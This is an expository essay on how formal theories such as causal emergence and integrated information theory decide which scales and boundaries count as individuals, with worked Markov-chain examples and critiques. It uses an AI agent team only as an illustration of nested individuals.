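# One best scale or several: how formal theories treat individuals at nested levels

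## Scales, boundaries and the question of how many levels count

Many systems have nested levels. Cells form organs and organs form bodies, while employees form departments and departments form firms. Researchers in neuroscience, biology and complexity science have built formal theories of such systems. Supporters of each theory take the result of its calculation to show which parts, groups or wholes are individuals, or which descriptions capture a system's causes and effects. Supporters of different theories disagree about how many individuals or descriptions can qualify at once.

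Suppose that a software company runs four AI agents as a team. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps. One agent plans, another writes code, and the other two test and review it. They share a memory file and a set of rules, and the company has a dozen such teams besides its human staff. An observer could count each agent as an individual, only the team, only the company, or all of them, one inside another. Biologists are used to nested individuals. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) give the examples of organelles inside cells and ants inside colonies, and they want a theory that allows individuals within individuals.

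### Grain and extent

Any answer depends on two choices that people often confuse. The first is grain, or how finely an observer describes a given thing. A log of the agent team could record every word that passes between the agents, or it could record once an hour whether the current task is open, blocked or done. Both logs cover the same four agents. The second is extent, or which parts belong to the candidate and which belong to its surroundings. An observer could count the memory file as part of the team or leave it out, and the same is true of the engineer who approves each release. Adding or removing either one gives a different candidate, regardless of how finely it is described.

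Grain can vary in the choice of units, the time step and the number of states each unit can have. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the current statement of a theory that identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal organization, lists options for the brain. The units could be brain regions, neurons or molecules, and the time step could be minutes or milliseconds. A neuron could have two states (it fired during the last tenth of a second or it did not), four, or 256.

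The main theories differ in what they compare. In causal emergence, which Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced in 2013, the researcher describes one system at coarser and coarser grains and checks whether causes and effects correspond more closely in a coarse description than in the finest one. Krakauer and colleagues score individuality by comparing extents instead. They draw a boundary between system and environment, measure how well the system's current state predicts its next one, then move the boundary and measure again. They admit that they give no procedure for finding the best variables and that the choice of time scale is critical, so in practice somebody has to fix a grain before comparing extents.

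IIT compares both scales and boundaries to identify a complex, its term for a set of units that exists as one entity. A complex must have a definite set of units, "neither less nor more", and those units must have a definite grain. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) states that a complex must score higher than every overlapping set of units, and that its grain is the one at which it scores highest.

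Grain and extent are not perfectly distinct. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) allows coarse models that leave out some states or variables and treat them as external, which looks much like moving a boundary. In the standard case, though, every state of the system stays in the model and only the grouping changes.

A single best grain therefore does not settle how many nested individuals there are. Suppose an analyst finds that a daily summary with one line per team shows the company's causes and effects most clearly. She has ranked descriptions of the company, but she has not yet drawn a boundary around the testing agent or around one team, and either may have its own best grain, perhaps hourly. A company whose daily and quarterly accounts are both informative is still one company, so several good grains do not imply several individuals either.

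### Transition matrices and an example chain

Comparing grains by calculation requires a complete description of how the system changes. This is usually a transition matrix, a table with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Each cell gives the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's state. A system is a Markov chain if its next state depends only on its present state, through fixed probabilities like these. The running example will be a small Markov chain from *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

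| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A system in state 1, 2 or 3 is equally likely to be in any of those three at the next step, while a system in state 4 stays there. An example would be a machine with three interchangeable working modes and an "off" state that it neither enters nor leaves by itself. Hoel describes a family of such chains, with any number of interchangeable states and one that never changes.

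This chain is good for comparing grains but poor for comparing extents, because its rows are states of the whole system and nothing in the table identifies parts. Jansma and Hoel (2025) concede in *Engineering Emergence* that such a matrix does not fix the elements or mechanisms that produce it. IIT 4.0 assumes that, given the present state, units settle their next states independently of one another. The chain breaks this assumption if its four states are read as the joint states of two agents, each either on or off, with state 4 as "both on". From state 1, each agent would be on at the next step with probability 1/3, so two independent agents would both be on with probability 1/9, but the matrix gives that outcome a probability of zero. Relabelling the states does not help.

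### Entropy, mutual information and intervention

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X with possible values x it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. In the example chain, the state that follows state 1 has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, because three outcomes are equally likely, while the state that follows state 4 has an entropy of 0.

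Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y, on average, for someone who knows X. Hoel's example is a light switch and its bulb. If somebody flips the switch up and down equally often, the bulb has 1 bit of entropy, and none of it remains for a person who can see the switch, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A dial with 256 positions that controls a lamp with 256 levels of brightness gives 8 bits.

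However, mutual information depends on what the system has been doing. If the switch stays up all year, the figure drops to zero, though the wiring is the same. In the example chain, a run that begins in state 4 stays there, so there is no uncertainty for the present state to reduce. A run that begins in state 1 moves randomly among states 1, 2 and 3, and the present state has no bearing on the next. The mutual information between successive states is zero in both runs, yet the system does carry forward whether it is off or working. Pooling many runs reveals this, but then the figure depends on how many of them began in state 4.

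The usual remedy is intervention. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(X = x) means setting X to the value x rather than waiting for X to take that value. An experimenter sets the chain to each of its four states equally often and records what follows. The mutual information between the settings and their results is called effective information, and it is the central measure in the original theory of causal emergence. Yuan and colleagues point out that Pearl normally sets a variable to one value rather than to a spread of values, and that if the transition matrix is already known, the effect of the intervention can be calculated from it without physically changing the system.

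That convenience requires strong assumptions. Jansma and Hoel explain that a row of the matrix gives the effect of setting a state only if the next state depends on the present one alone and no hidden factor influences both. IIT 4.0 likewise assumes a complete description, with known probabilities for every state that an experimenter could impose. Jansma and Hoel add that researchers often estimate such matrices from observations, without fully knowing what causes what, and that these estimated matrices do not generally encode causal effects. The agent team's logs, for example, contain only the situations the team has encountered. Krakauer and colleagues use recorded time series and do not intervene, so their scores depend on the observed run, as the example chain shows.

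### Coarse-graining and the lattice of partitions

Coarse-graining groups fine states so that each group counts as one. The finest description is the microscale, and the coarser ones are macroscales. To find the matrix of a macroscale, Hoel treats setting a group as an average over setting each of its members.

In the example, let A be the group of states 1, 2 and 3. Setting the system to A means setting it to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. Each of these states leads to a state in A, and state 4 still leads to itself. The result is a two-state chain in which each state leads to itself with certainty. All the randomness of the microscale is among the states within A, so the two-state chain has none. The same would happen if A had three thousand interchangeable members.

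Grouping states 3 and 4 into B is worse. Half the time the experimenter sets state 3, which leads to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and half the time state 4, which leads only to itself. On average, B leads to state 1 with probability 1/6, to state 2 with probability 1/6 and back to B with probability 2/3. The 2/3 is the mean of 1/3 for state 3 and 1 for state 4, so it isn't accurate for either state.

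Hoel and his collaborators set the system to each state equally often, separately at each scale, and this convention affects every later comparison. At the microscale, state 4 receives a quarter of the interventions. Once states 1, 2 and 3 have merged into A, it receives half. Jansma and Hoel defend this by analogy with the light switch. Anyone who tests the switch compares up with down, and does not weight the two positions by the number of atoms in each. They acknowledge that one could instead carry the microscale's weights up to the macroscale.

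A way of dividing all the states into groups, with no state left over and none in two groups, is a partition. Four states have 15 partitions: one that keeps all the states apart, six that merge a single pair, four that merge three states and leave one alone, three that form two pairs, and one that merges everything. Jansma and Hoel arrange the partitions in a lattice, a diagram with the microscale at the bottom, the all-in-one description at the top, and lines that link each partition to the next coarser ones. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, calls a climb through such a diagram a micro-to-macro path. With the present labels, one path runs

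(1)(2)(3)(4) → (1,2)(3)(4) → (1,2,3)(4) → (1,2,3,4).

Some pairs of partitions lie on no common path from finer to coarser groupings in the lattice. For example, (1,2)(3,4) is neither finer nor coarser than (1,3)(2,4), so an analyst needs a score to compare them.

The lattice grows very fast, from 52 partitions for five states to 4,140 for eight. Most of these partitions are useless as descriptions. Jansma and Hoel give the example of a computer whose parts are lumped together at random, with pieces of different transistors averaged into one variable.

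Extents are sets of parts, whereas grains are groupings of states. Four agents have 15 possible extents, one for each non-empty selection of agents. If each agent has two states, a pair of agents has four joint states and so 15 grains, which matches the number of extents only by coincidence. A trio has eight joint states and 4,140 grains, and the full team has 16 joint states and about 10.5 billion grains. IIT 4.0 holds that, in principle, one should consider all possible grains, and it also compares extents. Its worked examples are very small simulated networks.

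### Four positions

Once we distinguish grain from extent, we can state in one sentence each of the main answers to how many levels count.

- Only the microscale counts: coarser descriptions save people computing effort and add nothing else, a claim that *Emergence as the conversion of information* labels the "null hypothesis" of reductionism.
- Only the best scale counts: on this single-scale view, the description or candidate with the highest score excludes its rivals, as in the 2013 version of causal emergence and, for overlapping candidates, in IIT.
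- Every scale that passes a test counts: on this pluralist view, several can qualify together, for example each scale that improves on all the finer scales beneath it, which is the test that Jansma and Hoel use.
- No level is privileged: the phrase comes from the physiologist Denis Noble, who argues in *Biophysics and systems biology* that causation in living things runs upward from the genome and downward from all other levels.

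Noble's position can be read in a weaker or a stronger sense. *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* defines it as the principle that there is, *a priori*, no privileged level of causation. As advice on where to begin, this is compatible with measuring a particular system and finding that one level is privileged. But the definition also says that no empirical justification exists for privileging any particular level, which is a claim about evidence that a measurement could in principle refute. Jansma and Hoel read Noble's phrase in the stronger sense, as relativism about scales, and contrast it with their own pluralism. Noble's levels also run from genome to cell to organism, so they differ in extent as well as in grain.

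Someone could also answer the questions of scale and boundaries differently, holding that the company has exactly one causally relevant grain but still counting both the company and each of its teams as individuals. IIT rules out that combination because a team overlaps with the company that contains it, but it allows two separate teams to both count as individuals.

Finally, which scale is best depends on the measure used. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, observe that the existing criteria for emergence measure different quantities and can rank the same system differently. They add that even under a single measure, more than one coarse-graining may be optimal. A defender of the single-scale view therefore also needs a rule for breaking ties.

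## Choosing the scale with the most effective information

The theory of causal emergence began as a search for one best scale. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) scored each coarse-graining of a system by its effective information (EI) and kept the one with the highest score.

1. Write down the transition matrix of the microscale.
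2. Set the system to each of its n states equally often and record the next state each time.
3. Compute EI, the mutual information between the states set and the states that follow.
4. Merge some states into groups, average over the members of each group to get the coarser matrix, and repeat steps 2 and 3, now setting each group equally often.
5. Do this for every possible grouping and keep the one with the highest EI.

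A system shows causal emergence when the scale with the most effective information (EI) is coarser than the microscale. The amount of causal emergence is that scale's EI minus the microscale's, so there is none when the microscale has the most EI.

### Determinism, degeneracy and size

Let C be the state that the experimenter sets and E the state that follows. By the definition of mutual information,

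EI = H(E) − H(E|C).

Neither entropy can exceed log₂ n, so dividing by log₂ n turns each into a score between 0 and 1:

determinism = 1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when every state has one certain successor and 0 when every state leads anywhere with equal probability. Degeneracy is 0 when all next states turn up equally often over the whole experiment, and it rises as different states lead to the same few successors. Subtracting degeneracy from determinism cancels the ones and leaves [H(E) − H(E|C)] / log₂ n. Multiplying by log₂ n then gives

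EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

The difference in brackets is the causal primitives score (CP), which Hoel calls effectiveness in his early papers. It reaches 1 only when each state leads with certainty to a state that no other state leads to.

Noise and shared effects lower CP in the same way, as two chains with eight states show. In Hoel's chain, each of states 1 to 7 leads at random to one of those seven, and state 8 leads to itself, so determinism is 0.18 and degeneracy is 0. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's June 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, uses a chain in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1. It has no randomness, so determinism is 1, but degeneracy is 0.82. Both chains have a CP of 0.18 and an EI of about 0.54 bits, and merging the first seven states raises the EI of both chains to 1 bit.

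The factor log₂ n favours fine scales. When four states follow one another in a fixed cycle, CP is 1 and EI is 2 bits. No grouping can match that, because EI is at most 1.58 bits with three states and 1 bit with two. A coarser scale has higher EI only if CP rises by a larger factor than log₂ n falls. In the eight-state chains, log₂ n falls from 3 to 1 while CP rises more than fivefold, so EI at the coarser scale is well above EI at the finer one.

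Larger systems without noise can behave in the same way. Hoel describes a network of six AND gates, units that switch on only if both their inputs were on. Each of the network's 64 states has only one possible successor, but many states share the same one. The network has a degeneracy of 0.59 and an EI of 2.43 bits. Its best macroscale has eight states, a CP of 1 and a higher EI of 3 bits.

### The example chain

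In the four-state chain of the previous section, states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 stays put. Setting the chain to state 1, 2 or 3 leaves log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, of uncertainty about the next state, and setting it to state 4 leaves none, so the average over the four settings, H(E|C), is 1.189 bits. All four next states are equally likely overall, so H(E) is 2 bits and EI, the difference, is 0.811 bits.

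Merging states 1 and 2 leaves a chain of three states. The merged state and state 3 each lead to the merged state with probability 2/3 and to state 3 with probability 1/3. This removes some of the noise and raises EI to 0.918 bits, despite adding a little degeneracy, since the merged state now comes next 4/9 of the time, averaged over all the settings. Merging state 3 as well gives two states that each lead to themselves with certainty, and EI reaches 1 bit. The 15 possible groupings have the following EI values.

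| Grouping | Groupings of this kind | Determinism | Degeneracy | log₂ n | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1)(2)(3)(4) | 1 | 0.406 | 0 | 2 | 0.811 |
| (1,2)(3)(4) | 3 | 0.614 | 0.034 | 1.585 | 0.918 |
| (1,2,3)(4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,2)(3,4) | 3 | 0.082 | 0 | 1 | 0.082 |
| (1)(2)(3,4) | 3 | 0.070 | 0.024 | 1.585 | 0.073 |
| (1)(2,3,4) | 3 | 0.159 | 0.148 | 1 | 0.011 |
| (1,2,3,4) | 1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

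Ten of the 14 coarser descriptions do much worse than the microscale. All ten group state 4 with a state that behaves differently, which destroys the one distinction that the chain preserves over time. So coarse-graining does not by itself raise EI. Yuan and colleagues give an example with four on-off variables, A to D, combined into the pairs AB and CD. One rule for when a pair counts as "on" raises EI from 1.15 to 1.55 bits, while another rule for the same pairs lowers it to 0.18 bits.

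Adding more interchangeable states to the example widens the gap. With a thousand states, 999 of them interchangeable, the microscale has an EI of about 0.01 bits, while the two-state description still has 1 bit.

### Macroscales as error-correcting codes

Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2017) uses Claude Shannon's theory of communication to explain how a description with less detail can carry more information. In Shannon's theory, a sender puts symbols into a noisy channel and a receiver reads what comes out. The amount of information that gets through depends on how often the sender uses each symbol. The channel's capacity is the largest amount that any choice of frequencies can achieve.

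Hoel treats the example chain as such a channel, with the present state as the input and the next state as the output. Suppose the sender has a message of 12 binary digits. If each of the four states stands for two digits, she needs six transitions, but the receiver cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart and will make many errors. On average, 0.811 of the 2 bits sent at each step get through. If states 1 to 3 all stand for 0 and state 4 stands for 1, she needs 12 transitions and the receiver makes no errors. One bit then gets through per step, which is the capacity of this channel.

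A macroscale is therefore a kind of code in which several microstates carry the same message, so noise among them doesn't change the message. Hoel still holds this view in *Now published my new theory of emergence*, where he identifies emergence with the error correction that a macroscale adds.

The analogy also explains when causal emergence is impossible. Setting each group equally often amounts to using the microstates with particular unequal frequencies, so the best EI over all groupings cannot exceed the channel's capacity. If using the microstates equally often already reaches that capacity, no macroscale can have higher EI than the microscale. Hoel points out that this happens whenever the matrix has a particular symmetry, in which the rows are reorderings of one another and so are the columns, as in the four-state cycle.

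Hoel raises an objection to his own theory. If the ultimate microscale of physics were fully deterministic and no two states ever had the same successor, it would have a CP of 1 and no macroscale could have a higher one. He considers it an open question whether physics is like this. He adds that the search would still help scientists choose among the scales they can actually observe, where there is plenty of noise.

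### Equal weights at every scale

Aaronson's technical objection is that the gain comes from changing the weights between scales, which doubles state 4's share of the interventions in the example. He thinks a fair comparison should carry the microscale's weights up to the macroscale.

In the example, if the two-state description keeps the weights 3/4 and 1/4, its mutual information is 0.811 bits, the same as the microscale's. If the microscale instead takes the weights implied by the macroscale, 1/6 for each of states 1 to 3 and 1/2 for state 4, both scales have 1 bit. Matching the weights removes the gain in both cases. Aaronson notes that this holds generally, because a person who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, and so can always predict at least as well as someone who knows only the macrostate.

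Hoel replies in *A primer on causal emergence* with the light-switch analogy from the previous section, and adds that matching weights defeat the purpose of comparing scales. An experimenter who had to weight her interventions by the microstates beneath them would need to know the microscale before she could measure anything at the macroscale, and her result would depend on which microscale she had picked. Hoel also objects to forcing the macroscale's weights on the microscale, because he thinks this in effect turns the microscale into a macroscale. Aaronson read an earlier, five-page response from Hoel and stood by the argument in his post.

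Hoel and Aaronson agree on the arithmetic. EI at the macroscale describes what a person can achieve by choosing among groups. A manager, for example, might be able to pause a team of AI agents or let it run, but not choose the contents of its memory file. For her, the coarse description is the right one to test. But Aaronson's argument does show that somebody with full control over the microstates would have at least as much influence as the manager, because they could copy her weights. In the same essay, Hoel also concedes a different criticism, that nobody has proved EI to be the unique or best measure of causation.

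Eberhardt and Lee (2022) extend the point about weights in *Causal Emergence*. A sender can reach a channel's capacity by choosing the right input frequencies, but a natural system may have no sender, so nothing guarantees that the example chain will be in state 4 half the time. Hoel had suggested that nature may "intervene" on some systems with frequencies that match a macroscale. Eberhardt and Lee reply that EI then measures only a potential for causal emergence, and that whether a particular system realizes it is an empirical question.

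### Groups whose members behave differently

States 1, 2 and 3 of the example are perfect substitutes, so little is lost by merging them. The search for maximum EI can also merge states that are not perfect substitutes. Eberhardt and Lee call an intervention on such a group ambiguous and compare it to a change in total cholesterol. If the two kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, the effect of raising the total depends on which kind went up. Averaging over the merged states with equal weights produces a definite number, but Eberhardt and Lee see no reason why a real intervention should correspond to that average. Somebody who sets a thermostat brings about one particular arrangement of air molecules, not an even mixture of every arrangement with that temperature.

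For example, a machine has two working modes and an "off" state that it never leaves. From mode 1 it goes to either mode with probability 0.5. From mode 2 it goes to mode 1 with probability 0.5, stays in mode 2 with probability 0.3 and switches off with probability 0.2. The three-state description has an EI of 0.737 bits, and merging the two modes raises it to 0.758, the highest of any grouping. The merged description gives a working machine a 0.1 probability of switching off. This hides the fact that the machine switches off only from mode 2, which an engineer would want to know.

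The same chain illustrates Eberhardt and Lee's other complaint, that merging states before following the chain for several steps can give a different result from merging them afterward. If the modes are merged first, the probability that a working machine is off after two steps is 19%. If they are merged afterward, it is 18%, because a machine that is still working after one step is more often in mode 1 than in mode 2. Eberhardt and Lee also found a three-state chain in which one order merges two of the states and the other keeps all three separate. They conclude that the selected description partly reflects how often the investigator happens to take measurements.

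Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, offers a partial answer by checking whether each macroscale behaves consistently with its microscale over time and discarding those that do not. A strict check would reject the merged working mode but not the original example. It would also keep one of Hoel's own chains, in which seven dissimilar states form a group that the system never leaves. One of those states never leads to the sixth or seventh state and another does so with probability 3/7, but this difference does not affect whether the system stays in the group. The check solves much of the problem, but it is an extra requirement that maximizing EI does not provide.

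Eberhardt and Lee would allow causes and effects to have different grains, whereas the 2013 search always applies one grouping to both. In their example of a penalty kick, predicting exactly where the ball will cross the line takes a very precise description of the kick, but a rough one is enough for a goalkeeper who only needs to know left or right.

### Causal power or better explanation

Some critics accept the calculation but question what it measures. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) presented the theory as a rejection of reductionism and quoted Hoel's claim that "your agent description is really real". Aaronson answers that no reductionist ever denied this. He sees no conflict between saying that he scratched his nose because it itched and saying that his nose is made of particles that obey physical laws. He regards useful higher-level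 causal explanations as ordinary abstraction, and says reductionists object only to the suggestion that they are surprising.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) argues that more reliable interventions make for better explanations, but doubts that they amount to new causal powers. EI measures how reliably interventions lead to particular outcomes. This fits the interventionist theory of the philosopher James Woodward, which is mainly an account of how scientists explain things by asking what would happen if they changed something. Hoel himself accepts that the microscale fixes every macroscale. Anyone who intervenes on a macrostate therefore also intervenes on the microstates beneath it, so no one can isolate a separate contribution from the higher level. Dewhurst would say that only the description changes between the first and third rows of the table above.

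He suggests keeping the theory but interpreting it through Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. These are regularities that allow a more efficient description of a system than a list of its smallest details. Whether such a pattern exists is an objective matter, and comparing EI values could be a way to find it.

Hoel's *Primer* accepts much of this. It says that the theory contains nothing "spooky" and claims that causal descriptions of a system can be ranked, with one of them best. But Hoel resists the idea that the ranking concerns only prediction. *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives the example of a thermometer that reads 20°C. The position of every particle in the room would be enough to predict the reading, but that exact arrangement was not necessary, since countless others would have given the same result. The temperature of the room was necessary. If necessity is part of causation,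 the temperature, which is a macrostate, is the better answer to what caused the reading. This supports Hoel against the view that only the microscale can be a cause, but it does not answer Dewhurst's doubt about additional powers, because the particles' arrangement still determines the temperature. The larger philosophical argument over whether macroscale causes are redundant does not depend on EI.

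### Tests with other measures of causation

Even if nobody can show that EI is the right measure, it is possible to check whether other measures behave the same way. *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2022) does this for more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They include formal versions of ideas from David Hume and David Lewis, and three measures from Judea Pearl that turned out to match earlier ones.

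Nearly all of these measures combine two quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that the effect follows it, and its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect follows when something else happens instead. Ellery Eells's measure, for example, is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. In the example chain, state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 1/3, and the other three states, when set equally often, lead there with an average probability of 2/9, so the link has a strength of 1/9 on Eells's measure. At the macroscale, the group (1,2,3) always leads to itself and state 4 never leads to it, so the strength is 1.

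Comolatti and Hoel simulated a chain with 16 microstates that alternates between two sets of eight. They varied how random the individual transitions were and how often different states led to the same successor. They compared the chain with a two-state description that records only which set the system is in. They weighted the interventions equally, by the system's own long-run frequencies, or with weights restricted to states close to the actual one. They looked at a strong transition, a weak transition and the average over all transitions.

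Every measure showed causal emergence under some of these conditions. It was largest when the microscale was noisy or its states shared many effects, and it was larger for the weak transitions than for the strong ones. In some cases a microscale cause lowered the probability of its effect while the corresponding macroscale cause raised it. When the microscale was deterministic and reversible, it generally scored higher than the macroscale. The journal version, Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, reports the same pattern and finds EI to be the most conservative of the measures.

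Comolatti and Hoel report one condition with no emergence, in which they averaged EI using the system's own long-run frequencies as weights. This average is ordinary mutual information with matching weights at both scales, which is the comparison Aaronson had asked for. They respond that mutual information is not traditionally a measure of causation and that individual transitions still showed a gain.

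The result weakens the charge that causal emergence is an artefact of equal weights. In the example chain, Eells's measure still gives the macroscale link a strength of 1 if the weights carry over from the microscale, because only one alternative cause remains and its weight drops out. But a sceptic can object that the effect also changes, from "the next state is 2" at the microscale to "the next state is 1, 2 or 3" at the macroscale, which is much easier to bring about. State 1 on its own is already sufficient for that broader effect. The simulated chain also has a macroscale that is perfectly deterministic by design, however noisy its microscale. The study therefore shows that many measures detect a deterministic macroscale where one exists, but not how many real systems have one.

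### One scale and nothing else

*Quantifying emergent complexity* lists two shortcomings of the original theory. It depends on effective information (EI), and it picks out a single scale, "ignoring all multiscale structure". Hoel's example is a computer, which engineers can describe at the level of its circuits, its machine code or its operating system. A search for maximum EI would keep at most one of these levels. Eberhardt and Lee had made a similar complaint using the example of the sciences, which find causes in economies, in the people who take part in them and in those people's biology.

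This loss occurs even in the example chain. The grouping (1,2)(3)(4) beats the microscale by 0.107 bits, but the result leaves out both because (1,2,3)(4) does better still. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel calls it counterintuitive that the search can exclude the microscale even when the merged states are not truly equivalent, as with the two modes of the machine. His revised theory therefore lets several scales share the causal contributions.

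## The exclusion rule in integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) also accepts only the best scale, but it searches for the best boundaries as well. *Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) says that the 2013 theory of causal emergence arose partly because IIT needed a way to choose a grain. Supporters of IIT take the result to show which things are conscious, so in their view a set of parts with less than the highest score has no experience of its own.

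### Scoring a candidate

The score, called system integrated information (φs), measures how much causal power a set of units has over itself as a whole, beyond what its parts have separately. Researchers calculate it in four steps.

1. Choose a set of units in their present states and treat everything outside the set as background.
2. Find the next state that the present state favours most. For each possible next state, take its probability given the present state, and multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between that probability and the average over all present states. The next state with the highest product is the system's effect. A similar calculation over past states gives its cause.
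3. Cut the set into parts by replacing connections between them with random noise. Calculate how much this weakens the link to the cause and the link to the effect.
4. Try every possible cut and keep the one that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could affect. The smaller of the two losses from this cut, on the cause side or the effect side, is φs.

On the effect side, the loss from a cut is

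φe = p(e|s) × log₂ [p(e|s) / p_cut(e|s)],

where s is the present state, e is the effect, and p_cut is the probability after the cut. If one part of the set influences the rest but nothing in the set influences it, some cut does no damage and φs is zero. A set therefore needs causal links in both directions between its parts.

EI averages over every state a system could be in, but φs applies only to its current state. The set of units with the highest φs can therefore change from one moment to the next, even if the wiring stays the same.

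### From scores to complexes

IIT takes a complex to be conscious. A complex is a set of units with a higher φs than any other set that shares units with it, including its own subsets, larger sets that contain it, and sets that partly overlap it. Its φs must also be higher than that of any coarser-grained system that can be built from any of the same units. To identify a complex, a researcher therefore has to compute φs for every possible set of units.

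*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives an example with three units, A, B and C. A and B together have a φs of 0.17, A alone has 0.04, and all three have 0.13. A and B form the complex. All three together also have some integrated information, but the complex leaves out C because adding it to the pair lowers φs.

The researcher then removes the units of the first complex, searches the remaining units for the next one, and continues until no units are left. (Ties need a separate rule.) The procedure divides the whole universe of units into complexes that never overlap. It can accept a set that scores lower than one overlapping it. Suppose that {A, B} scores 3, {B, C} scores 2, {C, D} scores 1, and every other set scores less than 1. The first complex is {A, B}, which rules out {B, C} because they share B. Only C and D remain, and they form the second complex even though {B, C} scores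 higher.

### Why overlapping complexes are ruled out

The exclusion rule starts from an observation about experience. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) give the example of a person looking at a bedroom, whose experience includes both sides of the visual field but nothing behind the person's head. They think every conceivable experience is definite in this way, and conclude that the physical system responsible for it must also consist of a definite set of units.

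However, the existence of a border around one experience does not rule out a second experience that belongs to an overlapping set of neurons. IIT's supporters give two more reasons to rule that out.

One argument for the exclusion rule is the principle of maximal existence, "what exists is what exists the most". On this view, φs measures how much a set of units exists as one entity, so the set with the highest φs has the best claim to exist. *IIT 4.0* adds that if the highest score explains why one set exists as an entity, it also explains why overlapping sets with lower scores do not. Marshall and colleagues also argue against counting the same causal power more than once. If a neuron contributed its full power to a brain and also to a slightly smaller set of neurons in that brain, the same power would support two entities.

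The principle of maximal existence will not persuade anyone who already believes that overlapping things exist, such as a hand and its body. *IIT 4.0* offers the principle as a good explanation without claiming to prove it. The argument about double counting is more modest, but it leaves open whether a neuron's power could be divided between the two sets. The exclusion rule does have a clear benefit for a theory of consciousness. A brain minus one neuron probably has a positive φs too, whichever neuron is left out, so without exclusion one head could contain an enormous number of almost identical experiences.

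### Units inside a complex

The competition includes coarser grains, so IIT must define a coarse unit, called a macro unit. A macro unit groups several finer units, or several time steps, and has exactly two states, on and off. Marshall and colleagues allow only two because a unit with more states would need internal mechanisms to distinguish them, and the causal power of those mechanisms would inflate the coarse-grained score.

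A rule assigns each arrangement of the finer units to "on" or "off". It can depend on how many of those units are on, or only on the state of one output unit. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) added the second method, called black-boxing, to IIT in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* to handle things like neurons. A neuron's molecules do very different jobs, so averaging over them would hide what the neuron does, but other neurons respond mainly to whether it fires.

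Macro units have to pass an easier test than complexes do. A macro unit must have more integrated information than any set that could be built from its own contents, but it doesn't have to exceed larger or partly overlapping sets. Marshall and colleagues call this being "maximally irreducible within".

They show the difference with four units, A, B, C and D, all switched off. A and B usually come on only when C and D are both on, and vice versa. The pairs {A, B} and {C, D} each have a φs of 0.044, compared with 0.004 for A or B alone and 0.020 for all four units together. Each pair therefore qualifies as a macro unit, but the group of four does not. If each macro unit is on only when both of its members are on, the system of two macro units has a φs of 1.004.

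{A, B} is not a complex, because the larger system includes the same units and has a much higher score. It still qualifies as a unit of that system, because its score only has to exceed those of A and B taken separately. If every unit had to have a higher score than the system it belonged to, no complex could have macro units. IIT therefore allows a kind of nesting, since macro units can contain smaller macro units. But only the complex is conscious, not the units that make it up.

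The test on units is new in the 2026 version. In the 2018 version, researchers measured the integration of a coarse-grained system by cutting connections between its finest parts, often inside a macro unit. Marshall and colleagues now think this contradicts the claim that the system consists of macro units, so in the 2026 version researchers cut only between whole units. With this change, they need a separate test on the units, because otherwise they could group things that barely interact and treat them as one unit.

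In one illustration, each of four units has a φs of 0.024 by itself. Two unconnected units have a joint φs of zero and cannot form a macro unit. A very weak connection raises their joint φs to 0.005, but the pair still fails because each unit has a higher φs alone. With a strong connection, the pair passes.

### A minimal example with two units

The smallest system whose φs peaks at a coarse grain has two units, A and B. Each is a noisy AND gate that takes both units as inputs.

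| Present state | Probability that A is on next | Probability that B is on next |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only A on | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Only B on | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both on | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose A and B are both off. To score A alone, the researcher treats B as background and leaves it off. A then has a 0.05 probability of being on next, whether it is on or off now, so A has no effect on itself and its φs is zero. The same is true of B.

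A and B together have a slightly higher φs. With the connections between them intact, each stays off with probability 0.95. A cut replaces each unit's input from the other with a random one, which lowers this probability to 0.945, the average of 0.95 and 0.94. This small drop gives a φs of 0.005.

This is still higher than the score of either unit alone, so A and B can form a macro unit, α. Marshall and colleagues tried all 14 ways of assigning the four joint states to on and off. In the best one, α is on only when A and B are both on. If α is off, it stays off with probability 0.997, and if it is on, it stays on with probability 0.9025.

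A system with only one unit has no parts to separate, so all its causal information counts as integrated. The cause side gives the lower value here. If α is off now, the probability that it was off before is 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.0975), or 0.911. An earlier "off" state leads to "off" with probability 0.997, compared with an average of 0.547 over both earlier states. The score is therefore

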